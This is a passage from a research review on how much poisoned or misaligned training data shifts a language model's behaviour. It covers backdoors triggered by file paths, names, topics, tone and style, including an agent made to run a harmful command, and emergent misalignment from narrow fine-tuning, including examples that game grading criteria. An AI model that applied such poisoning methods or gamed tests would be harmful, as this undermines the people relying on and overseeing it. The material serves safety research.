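The filtering result is a clearer sign that the rest of the corpus matters. With most text about AI removed from its training data, the model still chose the aligned action 69% to 78% of the time. Text about other subjects may have taught it to favour decent behaviour in general. If so, the millions of civil documents in the usual explanation do have some influence, but a fairly small amount of text about AI can override it.

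The late additions also allow a rough comparison of amount and concentration. The midtraining and final-stretch models received the same 500 million tokens of added documents, which made up 1% of the midtraining text and half of the final-stretch text. On article questions, the misaligned versions scored 67% and 74% respectively, so a fiftyfold difference in concentration changed the result by only 7 points. The effect seems to depend more on the amount of added text than on its share, although both doses could have been large enough to saturate the effect, and the final-stretch documents had the advantage of coming last.

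### A disposition can still be narrow

The effect of the aligned documents generalised to new questions about AI safety, but those questions are still a fairly specific context. When Tice and colleagues gave the base models a standard personality test covering traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, the scores barely differed. The models seem to have learned from the documents how an AI system acts in a high-stakes decision, but little else about its character.

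The type of text also mattered. Tice and colleagues added fiction with kind and steadfast AI characters during midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. One set of this fiction had 881 million tokens but worked much less well than 500 million tokens of documents written around specific decisions. The researchers suggest that most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't generalize from a kind companion's behavior to a decision about its own shutdown.

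This makes the evidence for or against a disposition even harder to count, because a document's influence also depends on how closely it resembles the test situation.

### Toxic text

Toxicity is easier to measure than misalignment because automatic classifiers can score any text a model writes. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that five language models all produced some toxic text without any prompt, typically within 100 attempts. GPT-1 did so sooner than GPT-2, and the paper suggested that GPT-1's more toxic pretraining corpus might be the reason. The paper compared finished models that differed in many ways, so it could only suggest a cause.

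In a controlled experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. These posts made up 0% to 25% of the total. The models' output became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts increased, up to 20%. Increasing the share from 0% to 10% raised the average toxicity score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 41 to 50 on one set of prompts and from 31 to 46 on another.

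These increases are larger than they would be if a tenth of the model's output had become maximally toxic and the rest had stayed the same, which would have raised the scores only to 47 and 38. A plausible reason is that many of the prompts were hostile or likely to provoke hostility. A sentence that starts that way is more likely to come from 4chan than from filtered web text, so 4chan's share of the training text in that context would be well above 10%. Even a general tendency to be toxic may therefore consist partly of responses to particular contexts.

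The lowest dose above zero was 5%, or about a billion tokens of 4chan posts, which is far too much to tell us what a few hundred missed documents would do. Because Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, the amount of toxic text and its share rose together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered.

### Post-training can reverse the effect

After preference training, the model pretrained with 10% toxic text went from being more toxic than the model pretrained with none to being less toxic. It scored 27 and 13 on the two sets of prompts, while the other model scored 39 and 30. Li and colleagues' title refers to this reversal. Steering the models' internal activity away from toxicity gave a similar result. Li and colleagues argue that pretraining on a lot of toxic text makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress.

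The same reversal appears in Tice and colleagues' results. After post-training, the model with misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues think Li and colleagues' explanation may apply here too. However, the reversal did not occur in the models that received misaligned documents late, which were still worse than the ordinary one after the same post-training.

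*Safety Pretraining* (2025) offers further evidence that removing bad text is not enough. A model that had never seen unsafe material did not learn how to respond to it. Adding unsafe text rewritten in a careful, educational style made models safer, and adding explanations of why certain behaviour is harmful helped most. The experiments measured whether models still resisted harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics. Tice and colleagues similarly found that adding aligned documents worked much better than filtering.

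These findings make it harder to put a number on part (b). The number of documents needed to make a base model hostile may differ greatly from the number needed to make the finished assistant hostile. For some kinds of text, training on more of it may even have the opposite effect.

### Comparing the doses

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor held about 420,000 tokens. The misaligned documents that Tice and colleagues spread throughout training held about 13,000 times as many tokens and produced a 6-point change. This ratio doesn't measure how much more data a disposition needs than a backdoor, though it fits the popular view that dispositions need far more. Souly and colleagues looked for the smallest amount that worked, while Tice and colleagues never tried a small amount. The documents Tice and colleagues added late in training held a tenth as many tokens and had a much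 larger effect. The models' scores also usually settled early in midtraining, which suggests that less text would have been enough.

Much smaller amounts can shift a milder disposition at the end of training. *Bioalignment* (2026) describes further training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to remove its bias in favour of synthetic over biological systems. On a scale where zero is neutral, about 5.5 million tokens moved the model from −0.141 to −0.009, and four times as much text moved it only a little further, to +0.032. If these tokens had only as much influence as the same amount of text from the original pretraining, they would have made no visible difference. Text evidently has much more influence when it comes last, with little ordinary text mixed in or following it. A missed document in a web corpus usually lacks this advantage, unless it is in the final part of the training data.

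No published experiment appears to have increased the size of the corpus while keeping the number of documents promoting a disposition fixed, which is the test needed for part (b). Tice and colleagues list whether a fixed quantity of data is enough to influence a model's alignment as an open question, and cite the backdoor result as the reason to ask it.

The test would be simple to design but expensive to run. Researchers could keep the model size fixed and mix the same set of, say, 50,000 documents about misaligned AI systems evenly into corpora of 50 billion and 500 billion tokens. If the amount of competing evidence determines how many documents are needed, the shift in the model's behavior should be about ten times smaller with the larger corpus, provided it is small with both. This holds whether the competing evidence is the entire corpus or only the text about AI, because both grow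 in proportion.

A shift of the same size in both corpora would be strong evidence against part (b). Graf and colleagues' results seem to show this for brand preferences, but model size changed at the same time. The same experiment could also include the missing test of gibberish documents with no trigger.

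## Experiments with a topic, a style or an ordinary name as the trigger

Graf and colleagues' experiment with brand names suggests that ordinary words can be a trigger. The names of two carmakers were enough to bring out a planted preference, perhaps because few web pages compare them. If other features of normal text can also work as triggers, a few hundred harmful documents that a filter misses could act like a backdoor because they share a topic or a tone.

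The formula k/(k + m) implies that a backdoor's success rate should depend on how many ordinary documents share its trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors triggered by names, file paths, topics, sentence structures, writing styles and moods, and most of them worked. But a feature can look ordinary to a reader and still be rare in the training data, so a high success rate doesn't show that the model learned the backdoor despite competing evidence from ordinary documents.

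### Ordinary file paths in pretraining

Hu and colleagues compared an ordinary-looking trigger with a rare string in pretraining. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then post-trained each one as an agent that answers requests with computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. The rare string was a row of unusual punctuation marks, and the ordinary-looking trigger was any file path that included the name of a particular company.

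For each trigger, some models trained on documents that stated the rule in prose, and others on sample conversations that demonstrated it. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three runs:

| Model parameters | File path, rule stated | Rare string, rule stated | File path, demonstrated | Rare string, demonstrated |
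|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

On a single try, the largest model with stated rules produced the command 51% of the time for file paths and 2% of the time for the rare string. It had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths. After the first stage of post-training, paths from the poisoned documents worked on 92.2% of prompts, and unseen paths worked on 92.0%.

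The corpus was the same for all three sizes, so the increase down each column comes from model size alone. This fits the memorisation experiments, in which larger models memorised more from the same number of copies.

These results do not establish that an ordinary trigger works better than a rare one, because the two appeared in different kinds of request. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare string appeared in text attached to an unrelated task, such as checking when some files had last changed, and Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded tasks that asked for a download or an installation. Unpoisoned models never produced the command on either set of prompts, so the request alone was not enough, but it may have made the poisoned models more likely to produce it. To find out, the researchers would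 have had to put the rare string into set-up requests, or remove the company's name from the paths.

The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of the trigger's frequency. The company's name may be fairly common on the web, but file paths that contain it are probably very rare, and Hu and colleagues did not count them. Judging by their average length, there were about 500,000 poisoned documents, which could easily have outnumbered the ordinary documents with such a path. If so, the trigger looked natural but had almost no competing evidence, much like the rare string.

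The file paths also failed with few poisoned documents. In five single runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering both triggers, the agents never produced the command. With 2,500, the file paths had no effect in the two smaller models after all post-training, and the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest. However, these runs are noisy. One 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus responded to the rare string on 20.8% of prompts. Three models of the same size, with ten times as many poisoned documents and a higher poisoning rate, responded on 0.3% to 9.4%.

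### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The gap between stated and demonstrated rules is as large as the gap between triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while a stated rule teaches something closer to a belief. The clean conversations show the model how to use its tools but don't correct that belief.

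A more mundane explanation is that the model may have tied the behaviour to the chat formats used in the demonstrations. These formats varied, but none matched the finished agent's. The prose documents had no chat format, and they also came in a wider range of styles.

A test of the base model would have missed much of what it had learned. In the largest model with stated rules, the file paths worked on an average of 30% of prompts before post-training and 92% after its first stage. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning the chat format used in their tests.

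This probably means that descriptions of bad behaviour matter for filter design, as well as examples of it. The documents that Tice and colleagues added also included descriptions, such as news stories. A classifier that looks for hostile or dangerous text could easily let through a calm page explaining what an AI system will do in some situation.

### Names and everyday phrases

The strongest apparent evidence that a trigger's frequency doesn't matter comes from small fine-tuning experiments. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) fine-tuned models to classify film reviews or offensive posts. They used 20 names and phrases as triggers, including "Albert Einstein", "Shrek" and "needs more experiments", and added 50 poisoned examples each time. When the examples contained the trigger openly, "James Bond" worked on 97% of film reviews in one model and "Michael Jackson" on 94% in another.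 The success rate hardly depended on how common the trigger was.

But Xue and colleagues measured how common each trigger is in general English, while competing evidence depends on how often the trigger appears in the training examples. Famous names, such as the company names that Kurita and colleagues used, can be almost absent from a set of short film reviews. The main results also use a different combination of model and dataset for each trigger, which makes any effect of frequency harder to isolate.

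Less concrete triggers can cost far more. Xue and colleagues raised the number of poisoned examples in steps of ten until earlier attacks reached 99% success. These are the numbers for RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification:

| Trigger | Film reviews (67,349 clean examples) | Offensive posts (13,240) | News topics (120,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated text | 160 | 70 | 1,630 |
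| The wording of the prompt | 5,320 | 900 | 20,120 |
| A pattern of word substitutions | 6,750 | 730 | 7,810 |

Each trigger needed the most examples in the largest dataset and the fewest in the smallest, but the numbers did not grow in proportion to dataset size, and the tasks differ too much to say what caused the increase. The differences between triggers are easier to interpret. The words in a word-substitution pattern also appear in clean text, which may provide plenty of competing evidence for each part of the pattern. That would explain why this trigger needed so many examples, although Xue and colleagues did not test this.

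They also optimised poisoned examples that taught the association without containing the trigger. These examples worked only when the model divided text into tokens in the expected way. Those optimised for RoBERTa succeeded 93.5% of the time on RoBERTa and 5.5% of the time on BERT, a similar model with a different tokeniser. Counting the documents that contain a feature would miss such examples. But the documents a count ordinarily misses have not been optimised, so they are very unlikely to have this effect.

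### Topics

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compares topics with inserted words as triggers. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write negatively, or positively, about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In the topic version, any question on the topic was meant to trigger the bias. In the word version, the question also had to contain particular words, such as "truck" or "honestly". Another language model scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the original model's answers scored 0.13.

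Topic triggers scored higher than word triggers at producing negative answers, but most of their apparent advantage seems to come from the source of the training text. The most effective topic method averaged 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the researchers arranged the training answers, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 for the word methods. That topic method used training answers written by GPT-4, while the others used answers from the Llama model itself. When Das and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own negative answers, the topic trigger averaged 0.21, no better than the words. A version that used preference training reached 0.26 to 0.29.

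The poisoned share ranged from 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data. With GPT-4's answers, 5% was enough, and the OpenAI topic scored about 0.5 at both 5% and 100%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers, 5% had almost no effect on any topic, but the preference-training version reached 0.61 for Joe Biden at the same share. Das and colleagues do not give the number of examples for each share, so their results don't show how many examples a topic trigger needs.

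By design, the harmless examples never mentioned the chosen topic, so every fine-tuning example that did mention it was poisoned, whatever the overall poisoning rate. The model had presumably read a lot about Joe Biden during pretraining. This did not prevent the bias, but the poisoned examples came last and in concentrated form.

Positive bias was much harder to plant, and no method got below 0.10. Das and colleagues found that the model assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, so it had more to learn. A simpler explanation is that the model started at 0.13 and had little room to become more positive.

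### Structure, style and tone at equal numbers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, provide the broadest comparison at equal numbers of poisoned examples. They fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters. For the emotional trigger, they rewrote ordinary requests in an angry, cold, excited or humble tone and paired them with a fixed response. The table shows the range of success rates across the four models, with about 1% of the training data poisoned in each task:

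| Trigger | Following instructions (364 poisoned examples) | Classifying news (810) | Classifying questions (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 0–1% | 59–98% | 98–100% |
| Two words together | 86–92% | 56–98% | 82–99% |
| A fixed opening phrase | 98–99% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| A sentence structure | 97–100% | 99–100% | 93–100% |
| An emotional tone | 99–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

A tone or a sentence structure can act as a trigger, just as a fixed phrase can. The table can't show which of them needs the fewest examples, because most of the results are close to 100%. On the news task, an emotional tone still worked almost every time with half as many examples, and Liu and colleagues never found the number at which a tone stops working.

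The rare token worked well on questions but failed almost completely on instructions, which is surprising because it had no obvious competing evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single token did not reliably steer a whole generated response under their training settings.

A second comparison ranked the triggers in the opposite order. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, fine-tuned four models on 500 instructions, about 100 (20%) of them poisoned. With ordinary fine-tuning, a rare word activated the backdoor 96% of the time on average and a fixed sentence 82%. Writing styles worked less often, from 76% for biblical prose and 69% for poetry down to 50% for informal writing and 49% for legal language. In the Llama 3.1 model, five of the six styles worked at most 11% of the time.

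Both studies tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Liu and colleagues' rare token never worked, while Wei and colleagues' rare word worked 99.5% of the time with fewer poisoned examples. But the set-ups differed. Liu and colleagues inserted the token at a random position and wanted one fixed sentence as the response, whereas Wei and colleagues wanted a sentence added to a normal answer. The poisoned share of the data was also about twenty times as high in Wei and colleagues' study. Because of these large differences, neither study's ranking of triggers deserves much trust outside its own experiment.

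Informal and legal writing did worst as triggers in Wei and colleagues' results, and both are probably closer to everyday instructions than biblical prose is. We would expect this pattern if competing evidence from clean examples weakens a trigger. The result is only a hint, since they did not count how many clean examples were already informal or legalistic.

Wei and colleagues got much higher success rates after adding a training objective that directly rewarded the planted sentence. In Llama 3.1, the success rate with Shakespearean style as the trigger rose from 11% to 94%. Only someone who controls the training process can add such an objective, so ordinary fine-tuning results are the better guide to what a few missed documents might do.

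### How a style can act as one feature

The emotional requests had no fixed wording, yet the models responded to them as if they shared a single marker. Liu and colleagues looked for that marker in the internal activations of Llama 2. They compared neutral requests, emotional rewrites of those requests, and versions of the rewrites with the emotion removed. In two-dimensional plots, the emotional rewrites formed separate clusters, and removing the emotion moved them back towards the originals. The separation was present even in a model without the backdoor.

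If so, the model had already learned to represent tone in pretraining, and the poisoned examples only had to attach a response to it. In the two-parameter model, tone would be the feature t, however many different words express it. The model starts without such a representation of a made-up string, which could make the string harder to learn in some settings despite its rarity.

The evidence from the plots is a little shaky. When Liu and colleagues ran a detector for clusters of poisoned training examples, it found none of the emotional ones in the question dataset. They say this is because emotional and neutral examples overlap heavily, which is somewhat at odds with their plots. Their behavioural test is more convincing, because removing the emotion from a request while keeping its meaning cut the success rate from 93–99% to zero.

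The emotional trigger also survived later training well. After four more passes through clean instructions, it still worked 94% of the time in Llama 2 and 90% in Vicuna, while the success rates of two fixed opening phrases fell to between 60% and 81%. The clean instructions presumably contained neither the phrases nor many angry requests, so the difference probably doesn't come from clean examples that contradicted the triggers. The emotional trigger may have lasted because it relied on a representation of tone that the models already had, which clean training may do little to change.

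### Leakage to similar inputs

Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models mostly ignored strings that resembled the trigger. Styles have vaguer boundaries. Wei and colleagues tested their models, trained with the extra objective, on customer support tickets, a kind of text that was not in the fine-tuning data. This table compares how often the planted sentence appeared without the trigger, averaged over the four models from their figures:

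| Trigger | Ordinary instructions | Ordinary customer tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 2% | 3% |
| Shakespearean style | 2% | 1% |
| Step-by-step style | 3% | 13% |
| Fixed sentence | 5% | 14% |
| Legal style | 4% | 29% |
| Text reworded by ChatGPT | 5% | 68% |

Legal language and polished chatbot prose were the triggers that leaked most, and ordinary tickets may well resemble both. In Llama 3.1, 73.5% of ordinary tickets activated the legal-style backdoor. Style explains only part of this, because even the fixed sentence leaked badly in that model, possibly as a side effect of the extra training objective.

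The backdoor triggered by emotional tone also responded to surface features of emotional writing. Adding capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji to neutral requests set it off 45% of the time on average, compared with 98% for full emotional rewrites. Emoji alone set it off 31% of the time. These rates suggest that the backdoor was not well confined to its intended trigger, although Liu and colleagues take them as evidence that surface features are not enough to trigger the behaviour. The model may have treated the emoji as a sign of emotion.

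The researchers who tested other ordinary triggers didn't run the most informative checks. Hu and colleagues' agents never produced the harmful command on 300 everyday requests, but the researchers didn't try paths with another company's name. Das and colleagues checked that their models kept their general knowledge, but didn't test whether a model trained against Joe Biden also turned against other politicians.

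Leakage shows which inputs a model treats as similar, and so which clean examples could count as evidence against the backdoor. If a formal support ticket activates a legal-style backdoor, then training on formal tickets with normal replies would probably have weakened it. The m in k/(k + m) should therefore include inputs similar to the trigger as well as exact matches. None of these studies varied m. Their clean data appears to have contained few or no examples of the trigger's topic or tone, whereas the web contains many angry posts and legal documents.

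A few hundred missed documents that share only a legal style should therefore affect a model much more like scattered noise than like documents that share a trigger. If they were all legal texts about one obscure product, they could make up a large part of the training text about that product, and a model could learn to misbehave when the product comes up, even if nobody intended it as a trigger.

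## Fine-tuning experiments: misbehaviour confined to the context of the harmful examples

Fine-tuning a well-behaved assistant on a few thousand examples of one narrow fault, and sometimes on a few hundred, can make it broadly malicious. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is the most serious objection to part (b) of the usual explanation. If a general disposition has to outweigh all the training data that shows the opposite, teaching one should take an enormous number of examples.

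### A broad disposition from a narrow dataset

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole. The users had not asked for the holes, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

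In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. Far fewer examples can be enough. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or 295, gave roughly the same rate after about 18 updates, but a random 1% was too few.

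That number is close to the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to create their backdoor, but this behaviour needed no trigger. If a few hundred documents could produce the same behaviour in pretraining, part (b) would be false.

There are two reasons to doubt that they could. The model may already have had the disposition in some form, so fine-tuning only had to bring it out. The datasets also contained only harmful examples, with no harmless ones to counteract them.

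### A persona the model already has

Wang and colleagues looked for the disposition inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then raised or lowered each one. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Raising this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

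Their explanation, like Marks and colleagues' account, starts from the idea that a model acquires many personas in pretraining. A malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, so training can reduce the penalty on bad-advice examples by strengthening that persona, which also strengthens its other habits. Reinforcement learning gave similar results, although it supplies only a score for each answer and no text to imitate. This also suggests that the model is drawing on something it already represents.

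If this is right, the model had already learned what villains are like from a large amount of pretraining text, and fine-tuning on the 295 examples attached that knowledge to the assistant. The number of examples therefore doesn't measure how much text it takes to build a disposition. Pretraining on scattered hostile documents would have to teach the model what villains are like and also attach that knowledge to the assistant.

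The evidence for the persona account is good but not conclusive. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports it, but in one of its controls, a varied mixture of harmless data produced a shift about 90% as large as a harmful mixture did. *Position* also found that 4.5% to 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless datasets of unusual tastes. Low rates of misalignment are therefore hard to interpret without a harmless dataset for comparison.

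The form of the text matters too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated such features in four open models. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. They then fine-tuned three of the models on up to 1,000 of these documents, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers in any run was 4.6%, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. When they instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers.

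Missed documents are mostly ordinary web text, so emergent misalignment from neat question-and-answer pairs may overstate the harm these documents do. But the web documents may have failed to cause misalignment because they didn't fit the format the assistant was trained to use, and a base model in pretraining has no such format.

### Thresholds in mixed datasets

Mixing harmful examples with good ones shows what happens to a disposition when other training examples compete with it. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the harmful share. Misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code, though it was still mild for the code. At 5%, the toxic persona feature was already more active than before, but the models gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

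Five per cent of Wang and colleagues' 6,000 examples is 300, almost exactly the number that made Paulo and colleagues' model misaligned in 45% of its answers. Wang and colleagues' 300 came with 5,700 good ones, though. The models, subjects and scoring also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result is what we would expect if competing evidence limits a general disposition.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found a higher threshold. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with the correct share ranging from 10% to 90%. For finance, health and law, they saw noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong. For code, they saw none at any mixture. In their conclusion, they warn that safety declines dramatically with just 10% bad data, which contradicts their results, so this study deserves less weight.

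These thresholds can vary between experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the dataset, model and training set-up, and that two models with the same rate can be misaligned in different ways. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that recasting bad advice as a coding task, or the reverse, sharply lowered the rate without changing the content.

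The tests used general questions, so they could also miss a model that misbehaves only in the context where the harmful examples appeared.

### Poisonous fish recipes

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested for this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The researchers then asked the models eight standard questions that tend to reveal emergent misalignment, and a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea.

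With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. These are its rates on three of the sea-themed versions:

| Question | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| How to make quick money in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Whom to invite to a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe, so the model had learned to do more than poison fish dishes. It was also as accurate as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the fine-tuning had not simply damaged it.

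The rates are low, and only the highest of the three exceeds those that *Position* found after harmless fine-tuning. But a general side effect of fine-tuning should also have shown up on the matching ordinary questions, where the same model scored zero. The misbehaviour was less confined in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

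For a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with helpful answers to everyday requests. They asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. The misaligned share of answers, averaged over the questions, was:

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Without the code-like prompt | With the code-like prompt |
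|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In the original experiment, which used only insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, or 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. So making just a tenth of the data ordinary conversation almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, but reduced it much less in coding contexts.

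With the code-like prompt, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers hardly changed as the share of insecure code in the training data rose from 20% to 90%. This fits the idea that misbehaviour in a context depends on the share of harmful examples within that context. If few of the everyday conversations involved code, nearly all the code in every mixture was insecure, and only the amount of unrelated text varied. A mixture with 5% insecure code still produced misaligned answers under the code-like prompt.

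The type of clean data may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw some misalignment on ordinary questions with 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none in GPT-4o with 90%. Wang and colleagues used secure code as their clean data. Dubiński and colleagues used everyday conversations, which are much more like the test questions and so may do more to prevent misbehaviour on them.

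Some questions produced odd results that the average doesn't show. When offered a single wish under the code-like prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less often as the share of insecure code rose past a certain point. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models on each of three mixtures, and the difference between mixtures was too large to be chance.

The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, with both insecure code and bad security advice. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) repeated the fish-recipe and insecure-code experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. The fish recipes again produced conditional misalignment, at 17.8% with a sea-related cue and 5.4% without one. But the insecure-code mixtures produced almost no misalignment, with or without the code-like prompt.

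### Why the narrower rule survives

Some arithmetic with the training penalty shows why mixing in good data would favour a conditional rule. Take 1,200 poisonous fish recipes and 4,800 safe recipes for other dishes, and compare three rules that a model might learn. The first expects poison in 1% of all recipes, the second in half of all recipes, and the third in half of fish recipes and 1% of the rest. Counting one prediction per recipe, the training penalties are:

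| Rule | Penalty on the poisonous fish recipes | Penalty on the safe recipes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison is rare everywhere | 5,526 | 48 | 5,574 |
| Poison is common everywhere | 832 | 3,327 | 4,159 |
| Poison is common in fish dishes | 832 | 48 | 880 |

Without the safe recipes, the second and third rules would tie at 832, and the model could adopt whichever was easier to learn. The safe recipes contradict the second rule, which is general, but are consistent with the third, which is about fish. Adding more of them would increase the third rule's advantage without giving the model any reason to abandon it. Safe fish recipes, however, would contradict the third rule.

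Dubiński and colleagues give a similar explanation in words. Fine-tuning can reduce the penalty by changing the model's behaviour overall or only in certain contexts, and benign data mostly reverses the overall change. This also explains why a dataset can make it appear that general dispositions take more harmful examples to learn than backdoors. The harmful examples teach both, but the benign examples mostly remove the general disposition.

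### Adding good answers in the harmful context

Mai and Kaczér tested the competing-evidence explanation more directly than anyone else in this literature. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, plus 20% as many good answers to unrelated requests. In some versions, half of the added examples were copies of the other half. In some of these, the copies had the same good answers but an extra opening sentence describing the user's situation, taken from either everyday conversations or the bad-advice dataset.

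The researchers then asked general questions after a sentence that placed the user in the harmful domain, such as one about changing passwords at work. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Unrelated requests | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half are plain copies | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Half are copies with an everyday situation | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
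| Half are copies with a situation from the bad-advice data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

On questions with no such sentence, unrelated good examples reduced misalignment from 34–38% to 2–6%, but they helped much less when the prompt mentioned the harmful domain. Adding good answers in that context removed most of the remaining misalignment, as the competing-evidence explanation predicts. The models still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when users asked for advice in the domain, which also fits the explanation, because no added example answered such a request well.

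In the fourth row, sentences about everyday life produced about three-quarters of the improvement, even though they had no connection to the harmful domain. The model must have tied its misbehaviour partly to something broader than the domain, such as a user describing their situation before making a request, which counting competing evidence by topic alone would have missed.

The method also worked when 600 of the 6,000 examples were harmful. The misalignment rate after a domain sentence was 11.5% to 22.0% with no added examples, 7.5% to 18.3% with unrelated ones, and 2.0% to 4.1% with the copies. Only 31 to 77 of the copies contained a sentence from a harmful example. Evidently, a fairly small number of good examples can undo a conditional tendency if they have the right features.

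### Confinement without any good data

Misbehaviour can stay within a context even when the fine-tuning data contains no good examples, so competing evidence can't fully explain why it stays there. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models only on 1,247 examples of harmful medical advice. Every request included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. With that instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.0% to 1.0% without it. Adding good medical answers to the training data made little difference to either rate.

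When there are no good examples, the general and conditional rules tie in the penalty calculation, and the two-parameter model from the theory section predicts that half of the behaviour would appear without the trigger. Neither predicts Saxena's result. Earlier post-training may have taken the place of good examples, since it had taught the language models to behave well in ordinary conversations. The tags may also have been an unusually strong cue, because they appeared in the harmful answers as well as the requests.

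The separation was weaker for risky financial advice. Between 6% and 16% of answers were misaligned without the tags, compared with 21% to 40% with them. Saxena suggests that the harmful advice is harder to isolate because finance overlaps more with general knowledge. All of these results come from one researcher using one fine-tuning method, so the experiments would be worth repeating.

### When good data strengthens the effect

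Clarke and colleagues found a case in which conditional misalignment barely appeared without good examples in the training data. Their harmful examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for a task, always under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. After Qwen3-8B trained on 970 of these, 6.7% of its answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned, little more than the 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 20% of the 970 examples were harmful and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the grading-script prompt and 4.5% under the normal one.

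So 194 harmful examples did more damage than 970. The good examples had to resemble the harmful ones. When school mathematics problems replaced the good examples, the rate was 6.0%.

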